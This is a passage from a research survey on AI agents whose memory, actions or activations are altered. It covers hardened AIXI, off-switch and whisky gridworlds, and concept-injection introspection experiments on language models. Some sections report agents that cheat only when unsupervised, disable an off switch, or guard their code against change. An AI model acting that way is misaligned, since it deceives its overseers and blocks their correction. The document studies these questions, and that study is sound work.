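which is highest when p is 2/3, and is then worth 4/3.

Randomness can also help an agent with undamaged memory explore. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a proof by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, eventually gets close to the best possible reward in every environment of the broad class that these theories consider. This doesn't contradict Tewolde and colleagues, who discuss planning when the rules of the problem are known.

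Hibbard compares Theorem 3 to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. He ran experiments with players that used lookup tables to predict each other. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost, and one player ended up with all the resources over a wide range of settings. But a player that picks heads or tails at random wins half the games on average, however good the opponent is at predicting.

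An agent's log is harder to check if the agent chooses its actions randomly. Theorem 1 works because a deterministic policy allows only one action for each entry. If the agent gives every action some chance, any log is possible. The agent could still look for statistical oddities. If it turns left nine times in ten, for example, a long log with equal numbers of left and right turns should count as evidence of tampering. But a forger with a copy of the policy can draw false actions with the right probabilities. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent that chooses randomly could verify its own history.

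### Encryption and trusted storage

In Orseau and Ring's model, the agent never writes to its own memory; it acts, and the environment determines what is stored. Encrypting its history can therefore help the agent only in environments where some action lets it change its memory, directly or indirectly. No action does this in the environment that always records zeros.

An agent on a real computer can save an encrypted log to a file, but someone who controls the disk can delete the log or replace it with last week's copy, which will still decrypt. The agent mainly needs to know that the log is unchanged, and keeping it secret doesn't guarantee that.

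The agent's situation seems hopeless to Hibbard if all of its memory is exposed. He considers it more realistic to assume a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent could use it to keep the key for a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from the key and the data. Without the key, a forger can't produce the right tag for altered data. But a forger could still restore last week's log along with its matching tag, so the secure memory also needs something that changes whenever the log does, such as a counter.

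Computer scientists have studied this problem as memory checking for over 30 years. A common method divides the memory into blocks, calculates a short fingerprint of each, and repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single one covers the whole memory. The agent keeps this final fingerprint in trusted storage. To check a block, it recalculates only the fingerprints on the path from that block to the top, which is about 30 levels for a billion blocks. An old copy of the log fails the check because it no longer matches the trusted fingerprint.

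Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024) showed in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that checking a memory of size n this way takes at least on the order of log n / log log n memory accesses per read or write, if the trusted store is much smaller than the memory. They also describe a checker that achieves this. Reads can take a constant number of accesses only if writes take far more. The trusted store doesn't have to be secret, as long as nobody can tamper with it. If the agent can wait and verify a whole batch of operations at once, checking takes a constant number of accesses per operation on average.

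These results assume that part of the agent is out of the environment's reach, so they don't contradict Orseau and Ring. Checking each operation with only a few memory accesses also requires assuming that the forger has limited computing power, since an unlimited one could search for false data with the right fingerprint. Against an unlimited forger, the number of accesses per operation has to be roughly the size of the memory divided by the size of the trusted store. With a terabyte of memory and a megabyte of trusted storage, that is about a million. A checker can detect that something is wrong but can't recover the true history, and the trusted store is also hardware that could be altered.

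### How likely is this memory?

Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that has no trusted storage but knows its memory may be false. It doesn't know what it has done or how many steps have passed. To choose well, it needs to estimate which environments could have produced the memory it now has.

They start with a passive agent, one that takes no actions. Let w(q) be the prior weight of environment q. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, with the weights shrinking fast enough that they add up to a finite total Γ. The probability of finding memory m is then

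P(m) = the sum over all q of w(q) × (the sum of γₜ over every step t at which q writes m) / Γ.

This favours environments that write m often or early. Orseau and Ring accept the preference for early steps because no probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite series of steps.

Once the agent acts, it faces a regress, because what the environment wrote to its memory depends on its past actions, which depended on earlier memories it no longer has. To plan ahead, it must also simulate a future self with the same problem. Orseau and Ring avoid this by treating all sequences of t past actions as equally likely, each with weight 1/|A|^t.

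Suppose the agent can play 0 or 1, and its memory is a string of 20 ones. One candidate environment copies the agent's actions into its memory, while another always prints ones. If both have the same prior weight, this method makes the second about a million (2²⁰) times more likely, because in the first the agent would have had to play 1 twenty times by chance. That is reasonable for an agent that acts at random, but not for one whose policy is always to play 1. The method treats all past actions as equally likely, so it ignores the agent's knowledge of its own policy, which the check in Theorem 1 uses. Orseau and Ring themselves suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

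The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Tewolde and colleagues discuss, raises a similar question. Experimenters toss a coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, and others say one third. If we ignore its preference for early steps, the formula for P(m) gives one third, because it counts both wakings after tails. Orseau and Ring also mention counting only the first time an environment writes a given memory, which would give one half.

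Tewolde and colleagues later explained that either answer in this disagreement can lead to good decisions when combined with a suitable decision theory. An agent can also avoid the question by choosing the best overall plan before it starts. But finding that plan is NP-hard even when no sequence of moves is longer than three, which means roughly that no known method stays fast as the problems grow. Memory loss also complicates the probabilities themselves. *Law without law* (2017), which tries to derive physics from the states of observers, points out that observers sometimes lose memories, whereas the usual conditional form of algorithmic probability describes an observer that never forgets.

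Most of this later work deals with forgetting that the designer has planned. For instance, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it knows about unsuitable patients. The designer can plan for these gaps, but that doesn't help an agent decide whether a particular entry is false when someone has forged its memory without warning.

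## Can an ideal agent learn that it is being altered and plan around it?

If the clean-up robot can trust its log, it could use the log to work out which rooms scramble its decisions, and avoid them. A person would probably do this after one or two bad visits, but AIXI might never do it, however much computing power it has. Agent theorists usually introduce this problem with a cruder hazard than radiation.

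### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, claimed that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. His reason, which the reference entry *Anvil Problem* quotes, is that AIXI can't represent anything in the outside world changing how it computes. It therefore predicts that it will still choose the best action after the anvil lands.

This shows that AIXI lacks an important reason to avoid the anvil, but not that it would drop the anvil on itself. An AIXI robot could learn from experience that a crushed arm earns it less reward, because the arm isn't part of what makes the choices. Learning about damage to its processor is harder. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, even a sensor pointed at AIXI's own memory chips wouldn't help, because AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings but would stay confident that damage to its body can't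 corrupt its memories.

Hutter has suggested solving this with rewards. A person watches AIXI and lowers its reward as it begins to lift the anvil, so it learns to put the anvil down. This could work for anvils, but it only teaches AIXI to avoid a particular action, not that damage would change its decisions, so the person has to recognise every hazard in advance. At the nuclear site, the person would already have to know which rooms are radioactive.

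AIXI can represent one drastic change, its own death. Some of the programs in its sum stop printing percepts, so the weights of all the possible next percepts can add up to less than the weight of the history so far. If they add up to 80% of it, one can read the missing 20% as the probability that AIXI will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. In recent definitions of AIXI, death counts as zero reward forever, so if rewards are never negative, AIXI has a reason to avoid whatever it thinks might kill it. But its history can't contain a death to learn from, and a program that stops is a poor model of a robot that keeps driving with a damaged processor.

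### What the Heating Up game is for

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) uses the Heating Up game to make a point about how researchers measure intelligence. The agent earns 1 for taking the single prize and 10 for cracking the box, which requires reversing a hash (working out an input from its scrambled output). If the agent gets too hot, it earns 0 whatever it does.

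In the standard model, the environment receives only the agent's actions, but the heat depends on how the agent computes them. Suppose one agent reverses the hash by a long search while another already has the answer stored. Both take the same action, but only the first overheats. An environment that receives only actions can't treat the two agents differently, so the game can't appear in the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments.

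Wyeth objects that an approximation of AIXI would learn to avoid long computations, which assumes that the agent controls its computations. If it doesn't, Wyeth considers the game somewhat unfair, though the agent could still predict the heat after experience with similar situations. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIXI must lose the game, but it doesn't answer Soares's complaint about the measure, because it works by making computation one of the agent's actions, and the measure alone doesn't do that.

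Wyeth's harsher version, in which the heat causes the agent's own hardware to make wrong decisions, is harder for AIXI to handle. AIXI plans its future decisions rather than predicting them, so it cannot represent the fact that they tend to go wrong.

### When a reward-seeker only tries to survive

One way around this is to have the agent account for possible alteration when it plans. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite. At each step, the environment returns an observation and the program that the agent will run next. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs that program.

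When such an agent considers a possible future in which its program has changed, it works out what the new program would do, rather than its present one. It can therefore see that an action is bad because it would leave the agent with a worse program. Ring and Orseau call agents mortal if a change to their code can stop them from pursuing their goals.

They compare a reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically under the following conditions:

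- The agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own observations, including its reward.
- The agent can use the box to change its reward while still receiving all the true information from the environment.
- The environment can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give zero reward.
- The agent already knows the true environment and doesn't have to learn it.

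While it runs its original program, the reward-seeker does best by setting the box to give the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton replaces that program, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

The reward-seeker avoids any risk to its code largely because the delusion box already gives it the maximum reward as long as it stays intact. Without the box, it might accept a small risk in return for a large reward. Ring and Orseau think it is reasonable to expect a learning agent with the box to end up behaving similarly, but they don't prove it.

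The result doesn't extend to every kind of agent. A knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because a simpleton learns nothing, but keeping its code intact isn't enough to achieve its goal. A prediction-seeking agent can use the box to give itself easily predicted observations, but then it can't see threats to its code.

Caring about survival can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent thinks this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or even necessary for long-term survival, the agent won't find out.

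These agents can plan around alteration because Ring and Orseau included it in the agents' planning formula. The agents' history also includes the program that the environment returned at each step, so they can see a change to their code after it happens. The clean-up robot has no such record and has to infer from ordinary percepts that something is wrong.

### Blaming a bad player

AIXI's usual definition doesn't fully determine what it does after a corrupted action. AIXI is defined as the policy that is best from the start, which fixes its behaviour only in histories that policy could produce. If AIXI would always turn left at a certain point, a history in which it turned right is "off-policy", and an extra rule is needed to specify what it does next.

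The simplest rule is to update on the history as it stands and choose the best actions from there. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. The friend's moves show how the game responds to each button, but not that the buttons or the new player are unreliable. If radiation makes the robot turn right, AIXI learns what happens after a right turn. It treats the turn itself as a bad choice by whoever was in control, and plans to choose better next time.

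For example, suppose AIXI already knows that the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door to nothing. Then a fault inside the agent starts swapping its choices, so that it goes right whenever it chooses left, and the log records the door it went through. AIXI chooses left, goes right and earns nothing. The log now shows another visit to the right door with no reward, which is what AIXI expected of that door, so it keeps choosing left and never earns the reward.

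The outcome depends on whether the log records an action before or after the fault. Suppose the fault is in a motor wire, and the log records the command before it reaches the wire. The log then shows that "left" now earns nothing, and plain AIXI can discover that "right" works. To AIXI, the doors seem to have changed places. The problem is difficult when the fault comes before the record.

### Hardened AIXI

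Wyeth and Hutter devised a version of AIXI that ignores the recorded actions and works out what it would have chosen. Wyeth calls it hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics.

Let aₜ be the action the agent chooses at step t, bₜ the action it actually performs, and hₜ the record of performed actions and percepts before step t. The corruption function f(bₜ | aₜ, hₜ) is the probability that the agent performs bₜ when it has chosen aₜ, given hₜ. In the door example, f assigns probability 1 to the opposite door.

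The same corruption can count as part of the agent or as part of the environment. If it belongs to the agent, a faulty agent is acting in an ordinary environment μ. If it belongs to the environment, a healthy agent is acting in a stranger environment, μ_f, that sometimes changes its moves. The probability that this environment returns certain percepts is

μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = the sum over all b₁…bₜ of μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ b₁…bₜ) × f(b₁ | a₁, h₁) × … × f(bₜ | aₜ, hₜ).

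The environment μ_f takes in actions and returns percepts like any other, so if a program can calculate both μ and f, AIXI already considers μ_f as a candidate. Although AIXI can't represent radiation altering its decisions, it can model a room where its actions sometimes have no effect, which is just as useful for planning.

To learn this, AIXI needs a history of its choices, not of its performed actions. Hardened AIXI reconstructs this history from the percepts alone. It first works out the action AIXI would choose with no history, which is a*₁. It then adds the first percept and works out the next choice, and so on:

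a*ₜ = the action AIXI chooses after the history a*₁e₁…a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁.

This works only if AIXI breaks ties by a fixed rule, so that it always makes the same choice from the same history. Hardened AIXI then takes the action a*ₜ. The procedure resembles Orseau and Ring's policy check, but hardened AIXI replaces the stored actions instead of just comparing them. It still relies on the stored percepts, so falsified percepts would mislead it.

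The theorem is that faulty hardened AIXI in μ sees any given string of percepts with exactly the same probability as healthy AIXI in μ_f. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two also have the same expected reward. The proof goes as follows:

1. Pick a string of percepts and a string of performed actions. The probability that the faulty agent produces both is μ's probability for the percepts given those actions, multiplied by the probability of each performed action.
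2. The probability of a performed action is normally a sum over everything the agent might have chosen. But hardened AIXI is certain to choose a*ₜ, so only f(bₜ | a*ₜ, hₜ) remains.
3. Add up the results over all strings of performed actions. By definition, the total is μ_f's probability for the percepts given the choices a*₁…a*ₜ.
4. Healthy AIXI in μ_f makes exactly those choices when it sees those percepts, so this is also its probability of seeing them.

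Plain AIXI fails at step 2 because its choices depend on the performed actions in its log, which a healthy agent in μ_f would never see. In the door example, hardened AIXI reconstructs a history in which it chose left and earned nothing. It can then try right, find the reward, and keep choosing right.

The theorem shows that hardened AIXI handles corruption as well as AIXI handles any other unusual environment, but AIXI doesn't always handle these well. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Hardened AIXI has the same weakness, so it might, for example, avoid a room forever because of an early mistaken belief that the room is dangerous.

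The function f can also describe lasting damage by giving a bad action a high probability at every later step. The theorem still holds, but only because healthy AIXI would do equally badly in an environment where its buttons had no effect from then on. Hardened AIXI can avoid damage it has learned to expect, but it can't repair damage once it happens.

### What the robot should do

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for cleaning the hot room properly. Each time it tries, radiation has a 0.2 probability of corrupting its action and making it drive into the wreckage, which carries a penalty of 100. A safe room gives a reward of 2. The robot knows which room it is in but can't detect radiation.

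Plain AIXI plans to enter the hot room and clean it. It expects 10, so it prefers the hot room to the safe one. An agent that includes the corruption expects

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12,

and chooses the safe room. The difference between the two choices is 14 per visit. After 100 visits to the hot room, plain AIXI can expect to have lost 1,200, when it could have earned 200.

More experience doesn't help plain AIXI, because of how its log describes each failure. If corruption strikes at exactly the average rate, the two versions of the history after 100 visits look like this:

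| Number of visits | Plain AIXI's log | Hardened AIXI's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Cleaned, earned 10 | Chose to clean, earned 10 |
| 20 | Drove into the wreckage, lost 100 | Chose to clean, lost 100 |

In plain AIXI's log, cleaning has earned a reward of 10 every time, and driving into the wreckage is a bad action that it does not intend to repeat. Each visit makes it more confident in the wrong plan. Hardened AIXI's reconstruction shows that choosing to clean has gone wrong one time in five.

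The robot doesn't need an accurate estimate to make the right decision. If p is the probability of corruption, the hot room is worth 10 − 110p, which is less than 2 when p is above about 0.07. But a robot that starts out too suspicious can also lose reward. If it assumed p = 0.5, it would value the room at −45 and might never enter. If the room were harmless, it would miss out on 8 in reward for each visit it skipped.

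### Learning from small damage

Hardened AIXI could in principle use the same reasoning to avoid the anvil. Before giving it any powerful tools, engineers would let it learn about the outside world and then tamper with its processor in small, reversible ways. These experiments work best if the agent can see its own movements, for example in a mirror. It would then notice that its movements match its choices except when someone interferes.

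The interference follows the same physical laws as everything else, so a program that already describes those laws needs only a little more code to describe how touching the processor changes the agent's movements. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, so it should come to favour this explanation. The same program would predict that a falling anvil changes the agent's movements permanently, perhaps so that it never receives reward again. The agent would therefore avoid the anvil without having been hit by one before.

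One objection is that physical laws govern the agent's processor even when nobody interferes, so the agent might conclude that its choices never make any difference. Wyeth answers that the agent's undisturbed actions are very hard to predict from physics but easy to predict from its choices. The agent therefore believes that its choices control its movements except during tampering, because that hypothesis makes better predictions.

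This seems plausible, but it is an informal argument about what a learner that favors simple hypotheses would infer, and the theorem doesn't prove it. The inference from small pokes to the anvil matters most. Another short program might predict that only gentle, deliberate tampering has any effect, and the agent's early experience would fit that program equally well.

### Predicting one's own next move

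Wyeth has also studied an agent that needs no reconstructed history because it predicts its own actions. It learns to predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. When it has to act, it compares only its immediate options and predicts its later actions the same way it predicts everything else.

In the robot's case, this agent would notice that entering the hot room often leads it to drive into the wreckage, even though it never intends to. It would predict a loss of 12 and go to the safe room.

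Ordinary AIXI can't easily predict itself, because it isn't among the programs it considers. A reflective oracle solves this problem. It is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the same oracle, and it avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. An agent with access to one is no more complex than the programs it considers, so it can be one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth calls this agent self-reflective AIXI.

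The agent handles some kinds of corruption well. If an action is completely out of its control, any choice is as good as another. If it has a small, equal chance of slipping into each of the other actions, its best choice is still the action it wants. But it doesn't handle swapped choices the way hardened AIXI does. In the door example, it would choose left, because going left has always been rewarded, and would end up going right every time and getting no reward. Wyeth still finds this fairly reasonable, since a decision theory should name the action the agent wants if it has control.

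Predicting its own choices also creates a new problem for an agent, which Wyeth illustrates with an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to cross from one island to another and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. It would much rather stay where it is than drown. AIXI would jump in and swim, because it assumes it will choose well later. An agent that only predicts its later choices may not trust itself to swim, and so may never jump.

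Suppose crossing is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth -100. The agent will jump only if it thinks it is more than about 91% likely to swim. If it never jumps, it won't gather the evidence that would raise that estimate.

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues described a closely related agent, Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment. They proved that it eventually performs as well as AIXI if its behaviour is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that after an unusual action, the agent would fall only slightly further short of the best possible reward than it does on its normal path. The shortfall after the action must be less than 1/γ times the normal shortfall, where γ is the discount factor, the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall can grow by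 only about 1%.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth thinks it nearly assumes the conclusion. The island example supports his view, because the condition there amounts to knowing that the agent would swim if it jumped, which the agent can't find out by staying ashore.

Wyeth proposed a theorem with a clearer condition. If the environment is deterministic and the agent is confident enough that it will keep choosing the best immediate action, he argued, its overall behaviour should be nearly optimal. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it wouldn't normally take, and he suspects the theorem is false as stated.

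The island shows how this can happen. Say the agent is 99% confident that it follows its usual rule, and gives the other 1% to being a reckless agent that always jumps and then sinks. There are two consistent outcomes:

- If its rule is to jump, then jumping is what it would expect of itself either way. It remains 99% confident that it will swim, values jumping at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and jumps.
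- If its rule is to stay, then only the reckless agent would jump. On imagining itself in the water, it concludes that it must be the reckless agent and will sink. It values jumping at −100, and stays.

Both rules are self-confirming, even though under either one the agent would choose to swim once it was in the water. Raising the agent's confidence to 99.99% wouldn't rule out the worse rule. Wyeth suggests that "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem, presumably because they would favour the better outcome.

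He sees a trade-off, since an agent that plans ahead and trusts itself can't account for its own corruption. Hardened AIXI seems to avoid much of this trade-off. It trusts its choices but doesn't assume they will be carried out unaltered, so it would jump into the water unless it had reason to think that water corrupts its actions. This requires it to reconstruct its past choices perfectly.

Meulemans and colleagues have developed the self-predicting approach, mainly to study cooperation between agents. Their agents consider many candidate universes, each containing the agent itself. If the true universe is among the candidates, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the future differs from the past. This would include predictions about its own corrupted actions. But even an agent that correctly predicts everything on the path it follows can be wrong about what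 would happen if it acted differently.

### Joint AIXI

A simpler approach is to drop the reflective oracle and apply AIXI's method of prediction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this joint AIXI. Its candidate programs print the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so one of them could describe a world that rewrites the agent's policy.

The difficulty is that the agent's actions come from an incomputable process, so no program on its list generates them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They use a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, and a reward equal to the action. They show that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture, by contrast, always gives them at least a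 fixed positive probability.

This may not matter in practice, because Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and nobody knows whether it would ever choose such a harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to always add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, which would include the robot's radioactive room, but the question is open. Rescaling also has a drawback for an agent that might be destroyed, because it removes the missing probability that one can read as the chance of death.

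Joint AIXI might enter the hot room even with perfect predictions because, like ordinary AIXI, it plans by assuming that it will pick the best action at every later step. It could learn that many past actions were odd and still plan to clean the room properly. This is why Wyeth chose one-step planning for self-reflective AIXI.

### What the agent needs

All these agents have to survive long enough to learn. If every corrupted action in the hot room destroyed the robot, it would make four successful visits on average before the fatal one, and its log would contain only rewards of 10. Engineers can help by exposing the agent to reversible damage first, but only in the kinds of hardware they think to test.

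The alteration must also have effects that the agent can see. A corrupted action might break something behind a wall and leave all the robot's percepts and rewards unchanged. Hardened AIXI would then have no evidence of the fault and, because it only maximizes reward, no reason to prevent it, even if the damage mattered to the building's owners. Wyeth also suspects that hardened AIXI can learn that it has a physical processor only through visible effects of the alteration, and not just by seeing that computers exist.

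The largest requirement is unlimited computation. To choose its thousandth action, hardened AIXI has to recompute its previous 999 choices, and even one of those is beyond any real computer. It could save time by storing its earlier results, but radiation can change those too.

A real agent could only approximate the best action, and its approximation would probably improve as the agent got more computing power. When the improved agent reconstructed its past, it would disagree with some of its earlier choices and might mistake them for corruption. It might even conclude that acquiring more computing power protects it from corruption. Wyeth thinks this is possible under some methods of approximation but hasn't been able to prove it.

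## What do trained systems do when they are altered?

Hardened AIXI can account for the corruption of its own actions, but only with unlimited computing power. Real agents learn by methods that need much less computation, and whether they adapt to corruption depends on small details of the learning rule. Language models can also generate statements that something has changed them, which may or may not be true.

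### Overridden actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies settings where something else can replace an agent's actions. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses a in s.

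Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more function,

P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a really happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this is just π(a | s). Otherwise it can describe a damaged motor or a supervisor who takes over the controls. Wyeth's corruption function depends on the chosen action and the history, but P_A can depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might check what the agent would do in some other situation before letting it act in this one.

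### Why some algorithms ignore overrides

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward they expect after action a in state s. After each step they move one entry a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γN − Q(s, a) ].

Here r is the reward and N is the estimated value of the next state, s′. In the versions that Langlois and Everitt studied, a is the action that really happened. If an override turns left into right, the result counts towards the estimate for right, much as it does in plain AIXI's log. The algorithms differ in how they calculate N:

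- Q-learning takes the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′.
- Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even if an override then makes something else happen.
- Empirical Sarsa waits to see which action happens in s′ and uses the estimate for that one.

Suppose walking straight on is worth 10 in the next state and stumbling is worth 0, but an override makes the agent stumble half the time. Q-learning sets N to 10, and so does virtual Sarsa once its policy has settled on walking straight on. Empirical Sarsa sets N to 10 on some visits and 0 on others, for an average of 5. Only empirical Sarsa therefore gives the state a lower value because of the override, which can lead the agent to avoid it.

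P_A doesn't appear in the equations that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa solve. Langlois and Everitt proved that both converge to the best policy for a world without overrides, as long as every action keeps happening in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides in later states but not of its current action. Its equations sometimes have no solution, and then the convergence proof doesn't apply.

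Evolution strategies don't use such a table. They try many slightly different policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they adapt to anything that affects that total, including overrides.

### Cheating, whisky and an off switch

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small world with imperfect oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it randomly ends up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy, and if the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor replaces the real action with an abort that carries a penalty of 3.

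Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game, ignoring discounting.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
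| Evolution strategy | Reality | Behaves honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and was always honest would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt therefore call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because these algorithms cheat openly and so reveal the flaw in the reward.

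The other two tests used small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent takes a detour to disable an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward, but drinking it makes many later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

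Neither pair did what a designer would want in both environments. An agent should avoid damage to its own control, so it must learn that its actions can go wrong. But these algorithms do not distinguish a drunken stumble from a supervisor's override, and if the agent learns the same thing about human correction, it has a reason to prevent the correction.

As with plain AIXI, the outcome depends on whether the log records an action before or after the interference, so a designer can make Q-learning treat the whisky and the supervisor differently. It learns to avoid the whisky if the log holds the action it chose, and ignores the supervisor if the log holds the action that was actually taken. This works only for interference that depends on what the policy chooses in the current state, so it can't cover the supervisor who simulates the agent elsewhere. The designer also has to know in advance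 which overrides are damage, and can't log a particle strike.

These results come from tables with a few states, trained for up to 100 million steps. They don't cover the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models.

### After training stops

All these agents learned while the overrides were happening. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes made before a policy is fixed from changes made afterwards. Their example is a mouse on ice that slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it usually slipped the wrong way, it could learn over many trials to aim away from the cheese, but it couldn't adapt to a change made in a single trial after it had finished learning.

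Most trained policies are frozen, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. A language model's weights also normally stay fixed while people use it. If someone alters the model during a conversation, it can't learn a new policy by updating its weights, so any response to the change has to come from abilities it already has.

### Injecting a concept

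A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In activation steering, researchers add their own numbers to these activations while the model is running. The text and the weights don't change, so the alteration bypasses the observation channel.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this technique on Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. To find the activations for "bread", he recorded a model's activations as it processed "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the bread activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

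Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when he injected a concept at the right strength about two thirds of the way through the layers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injection before mentioning the concept, and name the concept correctly. None of the standard models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

The model failed in most trials. After an injection of "ocean", for instance, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. Random activations, which are closer to what a hardware fault might produce, were harder to detect than concepts. The model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even at about four times the usual injection strength.

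The warning, which an attacker wouldn't give, also helped. Without it, when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injected concept.

Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which matters when alterations are rare. If one answer in 10,000 came from an altered model, and the model detected 20% of alterations and gave a false alarm 1% of the time, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

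### Detection or a tendency to say yes

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes", and in small models this seems to be the whole effect. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this general shift fully explained the model's apparent detections of injections. Larger models may not have this problem, according to the same paper. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions with the answer "no" and found no such shift.

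*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with stricter controls. Across 821 injected concepts, detection rates at the best layers were 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama, counting only coherent answers. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 trials without injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama.

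They then asked similar questions to which the answer should still be "no". At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At some layers, the detection rate was still higher than the rate of "yes" answers to any control question, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the results, though it probably inflates the main reported rates.

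*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined the internals of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The finished model gave no false alarms. In OLMo, a model whose training stages are all public, reliable detection first appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

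In Gemma, a set of internal features pushes the model towards "no" by default, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers reset these features to their normal values but left the injection in place, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, which is good evidence that detection depends on an internal mechanism. The same paper found that models can detect more than they usually report. Removing the internal direction that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

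### Could the model infer it from its own output?

A model could work out that something is wrong from out-of-place words in its own output. Lindsey saw this happen with some late-layer injections and didn't count such cases as successes. In one answer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" out of place, and only then reported an injection.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, excluded this explanation by design. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed an opening exchange with wording fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked the model about it. The visible text was the same in every trial, so the only trace of the injection was in the numbers the model had stored while reading.

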